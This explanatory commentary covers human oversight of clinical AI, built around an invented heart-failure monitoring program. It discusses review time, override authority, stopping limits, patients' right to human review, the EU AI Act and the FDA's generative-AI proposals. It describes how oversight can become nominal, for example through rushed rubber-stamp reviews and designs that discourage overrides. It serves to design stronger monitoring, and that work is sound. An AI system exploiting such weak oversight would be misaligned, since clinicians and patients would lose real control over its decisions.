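A commentary can't show that patients do better in hospitals that meet these conditions, but a hospital can measure each condition and work out what meeting it would take. In an invented example, an ultrasound finally shows that doxorubicin has weakened the heart of the woman of 58. Her hospital monitors 200 people with heart failure at home. Every morning they send in their weight, blood pressure and symptoms, a program makes a recommendation for each patient, and a nurse reviews the recommendations. On a typical day the program recommends no change for 160 patients, a phone call or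 a new dose of water tablets for 28, and a same-day appointment for 12.

### Knowing how the program fails

The nurse needs to know what the program is for, which data it uses and when it is likely to be wrong. In heart failure, sudden weight gain usually means the body is retaining fluid. But a frail patient may lose muscle while gaining fluid and weigh the same, so the program may recommend no change even though the patient is getting worse. A nurse who knows this can ask frail patients whether their ankles are swollen.

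He also needs to see the evidence. Baydili and colleagues, who set similar conditions for meaningful oversight, say clinicians must be able to inspect the underlying clinical information. The screen should therefore show the patient's readings and medicines next to the recommendation.

Knowing how many of every 100 patients with a "no change" recommendation became seriously ill within a week would help the nurse more than an overall accuracy figure, which doesn't show which recommendations to doubt. The hospital has to work this out from its own patients, so someone must match the program's outputs to later admissions.

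Attendance at a training session is a poor measure of this knowledge. *From model failure to system harm* recommends testing how staff respond when the AI gives incorrect advice and when testers deliberately withhold its recommendations. The second test shows what a nurse notices without a prompt from the program. Training ten nurses for half a day would take about 40 hours of nurses' time, and the hospital would have to repeat some of the training after any major update.

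### Two hundred outputs at three minutes each

If the nurse needs three minutes to check each recommendation against the readings, checking 200 takes ten hours. Suppose the hospital has one nurse for the task, with five hours a day for it. Suppose also that 10 of the 200 are wrong (4 of the 160 for no change and 6 of the other 40), and that a three-minute check catches 80% of errors.

| Choice | Nurse hours a day | Errors caught, out of 10 | What the hospital gives up |
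|---|---|---|---|
| Hire, and check everything | 10 | 8 | The cost of five more hours every day |
| Check a random half | 5 | 4 | Any check for 100 patients, about 20 of whom have a recommendation to act |
| Check by risk: all 40 recommendations to act and 60 of the others | 5 | 6 | Any check for 100 patients with a "no change" recommendation |

Checking by risk makes the best use of five hours, but on an average day nobody contacts two or three patients who are getting worse. Because the program itself sorts patients by risk, the errors most likely to go unnoticed are those where it wrongly rates a patient as low risk. The hospital could reduce this danger by choosing the 60 patients differently, for example by starting with those who have recently left hospital. A deferral rule is a more formal way to make this choice.

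The hospital could also have the nurse check all 200 at 90 seconds each. If he caught only 40% of errors at that speed, he would catch 4, no more than if he checked a random half properly, yet every patient would be recorded as reviewed by a nurse.

Five more hours a day is 1,825 hours a year, which costs €73,000 at €40 an hour. Compared with checking by risk, the extra hours would catch 2 more errors a day, or 730 a year, at €100 each. That is good value if a fair number of those errors would have led to a hospital stay, but not if most would have shown up in the next morning's readings anyway. The money may also not be enough to staff these hours if the only nurses who understand heart failure already work on a ward that needs them.

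Before it buys the program, the hospital should count the time staff will spend checking its output. If a nurse would need five minutes per patient without the program, monitoring 200 people would take 16 hours and 40 minutes a day. If checking all the output takes 10 hours, the hospital saves 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, although a sales brochure might present the full 16 hours and 40 minutes as time saved.

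*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that staff might only need to audit administrative tasks done by AI afterwards, while decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger controls before they take effect. Nurses can then spend their time checking doses rather than the wording of appointment reminders.

Software can record how long each recommendation stays open on a nurse's screen. If the nurse is meant to spend three minutes checking each one, a median of ten seconds would show that this isn't happening, though a longer time wouldn't prove that the nurse was paying attention.

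### Authority to say no

A nurse has real authority if he can reject the software's recommendation without persuading a manager first and without being penalised. A target for how often staff must agree with the software, like the one STAT reported at naviHealth, takes that authority away.

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions define who reviews AI-mediated decisions, when and with what information, whether reviewers can reverse a decision, and how they document the review. *Beyond Automation* adds a route for escalation. In the heart failure service, the nurse might overrule "no change" himself but need a doctor to approve a different dose. If five doses a day are in dispute and each takes the doctor six minutes, the hospital has to set aside half an hour of a doctor's time every day, when the nurse can reach her.

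The design of the screen can also discourage staff from rejecting recommendations. Suppose accepting one takes a single click and rejecting one takes three minutes of typing. A nurse who rejects 24 recommendations then spends 72 minutes typing, so he has a reason to accept doubtful ones. Letting him choose from a short list of reasons would make rejecting faster.

Hospitals can count how often staff override the software, but few studies report it. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies, and only 4 reported how often clinicians overrode alerts. The rates ranged from 12% to 38%.

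An override rate is hard to interpret by itself. At 12%, the nurse would override 24 of 200 recommendations. Even if he caught 8 of the 10 errors, the other 16 overrides would have replaced sound advice. A rate close to zero might mean that the program is excellent, or that the nurse has stopped questioning its recommendations. To find out which, the hospital has to track patients' outcomes after both accepted and overridden recommendations, and test whether the nurse rejects recommendations the hospital knows are wrong.

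### A way to change what happens

Suppose the program texts patients their new doses at six in the morning, but the nurse with the authority to overrule it starts work at eight. By then, some patients will already have taken the tablets. The hospital could hold the texts until he has checked them, which delays treatment by at least two hours, or pay someone to start at six. The useful measures are the share of overrides that changed what the patient received and how long each change took.

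Intervening also requires people to provide the care. If the clinic has room for 8 same-day appointments and the program recommends 12, the queue grows by 4 a day. After ten working days, 40 patients are waiting, and a new patient waits a week for a "same-day" appointment. *From model failure to system harm* warns that better detection can degrade care if referrals exceed the capacity of specialists or diagnostic services. The patient with the most dangerous symptoms may then wait behind people whom the program flagged as a precaution.

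Before launch, the hospital should choose whether to add clinics, monitor fewer people, or raise the threshold for an appointment and accept that it will miss more patients who are getting worse. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* advises organisations to require evidence that each output leads to a clear clinical action and that the existing workflow can absorb the extra work.

### From purchase to launch

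The reviewing nurse can't create any of these conditions alone. He didn't choose the program, write the contract or set the number of clinic appointments. The table shows one way to assign the decisions over the program's life.

| Stage | Who decides | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | A committee of clinicians, technical staff, managers and patients | Whether it worked for similar patients, and what checking it will cost |
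| Local testing | The lead heart failure nurse, as the program's named owner | How often it misses patients who are later admitted |
| Launch | The committee | Whether the reviewers, clinic appointments and fallback are ready |
| Monitoring | A safety officer from outside the service, who can pause the program the same day | Whether it has crossed a limit set before launch |
| Update | The owner, with the safety officer's agreement | Where the old and new versions disagree |
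| Withdrawal | The committee | Who will watch the patients afterwards |

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends a committee and an accountable owner for each tool, and recommends starting governance before purchase. A hospital also has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it can insist on notice of updates, access to the program's logs, a way to restore the previous version, and a copy of its records if it leaves the vendor.

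A regulator's approval of an AI tool does not establish whether it will work in a particular hospital. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, warns buyers that the documents supporting an approval may contain too little information about which patients the developer tested the tool on, or how well it works there.

Local testing can begin with two months in silent mode, when the nurses don't see the program's recommendations and continue to phone each patient once a week. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, which is about brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, recommends this kind of test partly to see how a system handles failures. In the heart failure service, a failure might be scales that send a patient's weight in pounds when the program is set up for kilograms.

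If about one patient a day is admitted, the two-month test covers 60 admissions. If the program would have warned of 48 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 68% to 88%. Two months is therefore long enough to reject a very poor program, but too short to distinguish a good one from a fairly good one.

Silent testing can't show how the nurses will respond to the recommendations. The committee might therefore launch the program with 40 patients, watch how the reviewers and the clinic cope, and add the rest later.

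### When to stop

*Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, written for public health agencies, advises deciding in advance what would lead to an AI program being retrained or suspended. A hospital that waits until something goes wrong may find the program harder to stop, because staff will depend on it and managers will have paid for it.

A program with 80% sensitivity should miss about 6 of the 30 admissions in a month. The hospital might pause it if it misses 11 or more. A sound program would reach that limit by chance in about one month out of 40. But if the program's miss rate doubled to 40%, it would reach the limit in only about 70% of months, so the fault could last for several weeks or longer. Lowering the limit to 9 would raise the chance of detecting that fault within a month to about 90%, but would also pause a sound program in about one month out of eight.

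The choice between these limits depends on how much harm pausing the program would do, so it can't be made by formula. If the nurses can easily go back to phoning patients, the stricter limit makes sense. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists which measures should trigger action as a question for future research, so hospitals that set such limits today are partly guessing. Some events should stop the program the first time they happen, such as sending one patient's dose to another patient.

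### Checking the program and the people

The override log should record the recommendation, the version of the program, the nurse's decision and reason, and whether the patient was admitted in the following week. One entry means little, but if nurses keep rejecting "no change" for frail patients, the muscle-loss problem will be visible in the log and the owner can report it to the developer. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* sensibly limits detailed notes to outputs that materially affect care, so that staff can reconstruct what happened without writing defensive notes about everything.

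Errors that nobody noticed don't appear in the log, so the safety officer also compares missed admissions across groups of patients. Suppose 36 of the 360 patients admitted over a year don't speak the local language well, and the program missed 12 of them, or 33%, compared with 20% of the others. Even if the program worked equally well for both groups, there would be about a 4% chance of it missing at least that many. An officer who compares ten groups a year should therefore expect an occasional false alarm, but she would still be right to look for a cause, such as patients misunderstanding the daily questions about their symptoms.

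To test whether reviewers catch errors, the hospital could add four invented patients with wrong recommendations to the nurse's list each week. Checking them would take him 12 minutes a week and produce about 200 results in a year. Someone would also have to write believable cases.

Nurses also need practice without the program, whatever the evidence on deskilling eventually shows, because one day they will have to work without it. Once a month, the screen could hide the recommendations for 40 patients until the nurse has decided what to do. Each patient would take five minutes instead of three, which adds 80 minutes a month. Hiding the recommendations is safer than switching the program off, because the nurse still sees any warning a few minutes later.

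### Updates, breakdowns and withdrawal

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* points out that evidence for one version of a model doesn't automatically apply to a modified one. Repeating the whole local test for every update would be slow, but the hospital can run both versions on the same two months of stored readings, which produces 12,000 pairs of recommendations. If the versions disagree on 3% of them, a nurse can examine those 360 cases in 18 hours, while examining all 12,000 would take 600 hours. This comparison can't find mistakes that both versions make, so the other checks have to continue.

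Staff also have to know which version of an AI tool they are using. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, a summary of evidence from Australia, suggests keeping a register that lists each tool's version, responsible parties, authorised users and last review date.

When the program fails, the nurses in this example go back to phoning every patient once a week. That means 40 calls each weekday, which take four hours at six minutes each, and the reviewing nurse can fit them into his five hours. The plan would not work if the hospital had cut his post because the program saved time. The nurse must also be able to tell that the program has failed, since a screen that still shows yesterday's "no change" is more dangerous than a blank one.

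Eventually the hospital will retire the program, perhaps because a better one exists or the developer has stopped supporting it. Under the PH-RAIC framework, agencies should plan for this, including what will happen to the data and whom to tell. In home monitoring, the hospital should tell patients first. Otherwise the woman with the weakened heart may keep weighing herself every morning, thinking that someone is checking her readings when no one receives them.

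### A patient's right to a human review

Suppose a program recommends no change for a patient who has started waking at night short of breath. Her weight and blood pressure don't show this, so she needs a way to challenge the recommendation.

Yu argues that patients should be able to know what AI is doing in their care, to decline or contest it, and to reach a person who can change the outcome. If a program reads a patient's figures each morning, she needs to know that it does, that a person might not check a "no change" recommendation, and which number to ring if she disagrees. Telling her only that "AI is used" would not be enough. The person who answers her call should review her symptoms and records afresh, not just read the program's recommendation back to her.

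If 4 of the 200 patients ask for a review each day and each review takes 15 minutes, the hospital needs another hour of a nurse's time a day. It can measure how long patients wait, how often the review changes the decision and who asks. Who asks matters because, as Yu notes, the patients who could benefit most from such rights are often the least able to use them. A telephone line with an interpreter would reach people who would not be reached by an online form.

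The right to decline AI is of little use to patients without a reasonable alternative, as Yu also says. Here the weekly phone call can be both the fallback and the alternative. If 20 patients chose it, the nurse would make four calls each weekday, taking 24 minutes in total. Declining would put a patient at a greater disadvantage in a service with no such alternative, for example if the only human appointment were three months away.

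Some patients can't use these rights themselves. An unconscious patient in an emergency department can't choose, and she might die while staff look for a relative. The children of a man with dementia may disagree about whether he should have the monitoring. Yu calls for exceptions that depend on the risk, but doesn't say who should decide when people with a legitimate say disagree.

Patients seem to want a human involved. In an international survey that Baydili and colleagues cite, 92.3% of patients thought it necessary for a doctor to oversee AI during endoscopy. The survey does not show whether patients would accept a longer wait or a higher bill for that oversight.

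### What hospitals do now

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a review of clinical AI deployments described in 12 studies, suggests that supervision often fades after launch. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight once the software was in use. The review proposes a six-point checklist covering design through to maintenance.

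Yesil's conclusion that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent" goes further than the finding allows. A study may describe how a hospital built its software and leave out what the hospital did afterwards. Twelve studies is also a small sample. Even if a fifth of all deployments had a formal mechanism, there would be about a one in 15 chance of finding none among 12. The review is good evidence that such mechanisms are uncommon in published accounts, but weaker evidence about hospitals in general.

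Abdelqader and colleagues write that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated, and that hospitals rarely have money to audit how the tools affect different groups. They describe the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment, in which models built before the pandemic became unpredictable because patients and hospitals had changed. Of 50 studies of decision-support systems, only 12 tested a system prospectively or in real time, and 32 reported technical performance without saying how clinicians used the system. In Australia, a national policy roadmap from AAAiH (2026), an alliance for AI in health care, says that surveillance of AI in routine use needs immediate priority and resources.

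The cost of auditing helps to explain the gap. If a hospital has 30 AI tools and each needs two days of auditing a month, it needs about three full-time staff to do the work. A small hospital could spend less by buying fewer tools or by sharing audits with others that use the same ones, though sharing would still leave it to check its own reviewers, clinics and fallback.

### European law

The EU AI Act turns parts of the four conditions into legal duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI used for diagnosis, triage and clinical decision support. Article 14 applies mainly to developers, who must design systems that people can oversee. Shojaei and colleagues give the examples of pause and override controls and confidence indicators. Oversight must also be proportionate to the risk. The Act adds to European medical device law, which requires safety mechanisms but does not specifically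 require human oversight.

Article 26 applies to organisations that use the system. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that a hospital must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

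Article 26 covers knowledge by requiring competence and training, and it names authority explicitly, but it does not mention time. A regulator could argue that a nurse with five hours to review 200 outputs lacks "the necessary support", but a hospital could reply that he has a manual, a helpline and a supervisor. The Act sets no minimum review time, and probably couldn't, because a sensible minimum for a dose change would be far too long for an appointment reminder.

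Dennstädt and colleagues expect the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to become enforceable in August 2026, but the Act as adopted in 2024 gave AI in regulated medical devices until August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties to no later than December 2027 for systems such as emergency triage and August 2028 for medical devices. A hospital therefore has to check which deadline currently applies to each of its tools.

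Many hospitals could use the extra time. In a European study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act, and they worried about the money and organisation that complying would take. The Act also requires hospitals to explain, on request, the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions about a person. European law doesn't specify what makes such an explanation meaningful to a patient.

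### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of ideas for regulating devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other new content. The document is not guidance, changes no rules and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in September that no medical device on the American market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

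*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes grading each device on two scales. The first has four levels of independence. If a language model ran the heart failure program, it would be "non-directive" if it only summarised a patient's readings, "action directing" if it told the nurse to raise a dose, "action taking" if it changed the dose under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous if it changed the dose alone. The second scale grades the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A wrong dose of water tablets might make one patient dizzy and damage another's kidneys.

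Lenz compares the scales to the usual way of judging risk, in which independence affects how likely an error is to cause harm and consequence affects how bad the harm is. The comparison holds only if supervision stops a good share of errors. If the nurse approves 200 dose changes an hour, the supervised program is almost as risky as the autonomous one, although it is rated a level lower. The FDA could avoid underrating this risk by asking developers for evidence of how many errors reviewers catch under realistic conditions.

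The paper also considers modelling device tests on the training and licensing of doctors. A device would first undergo standard tests of its clinical knowledge, analysis and safety. Developers would then confirm the results with real patient data, a silent trial, actors playing patients, reviews by clinicians or a prospective study. The device would later be re-tested periodically, much as some doctors must renew their qualifications.

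A company that builds devices on someone else's general-purpose model may not know how that model works. The FDA therefore raises the idea of a master file, in which the model's developer could voluntarily give the agency technical information. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the company selling the device would still have to show that its device is safe and effective.

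### What the comments dispute

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the autumn, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. One dispute is over the word "competency". In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers and AI companies among others, is concerned that the word implies a general, human-like ability. It wants separate tests of defined tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to call for help.

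The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Lenz reports that the FDA would judge the finished device for its intended use, and thinks the proposed tests are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. The difference would matter if developers could skip tests for one task because their system scored well on another. A doctor who passes her exams is allowed to treat conditions the exams didn't cover, but an AI system's success in one task is weak evidence that it can do another.

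The Chamber supports the two scales but finds the boundaries unclear. It warns that companies may design products to fall just below a boundary instead of reducing the risk. It also objects to treating a device as riskier simply because patients use it. A program that lists questions for a patient's next appointment is indeed less dangerous than one that tells her to change a dose tonight. But a patient often has no clinician beside her to notice a mistake, so the FDA has good reason to ask who, if anyone, will see the output before she acts on it.

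The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which could bring useful devices to patients sooner. Lenz doubts that this will happen, because the agency has allowed such exchanges in principle before but has been reluctant to make them in practice. The state of monitoring is a stronger reason for caution. If hospitals seldom have a formal way to keep checking software after launch, developers may never provide the evidence they promise to collect later, unless approval lapses without it.

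Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. American states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products, and a program that diagnoses and prescribes looks like both a doctor and a product.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate the devices. Providers would gain from such a rule, but they are right that a nurse can't inspect a model's training data. However, the maker of the heart failure program can't hire a second nurse or open another clinic. The FDA can require the company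 to state how long a safe check takes, but whoever controls the hospital's budget has to pay for the ten hours.
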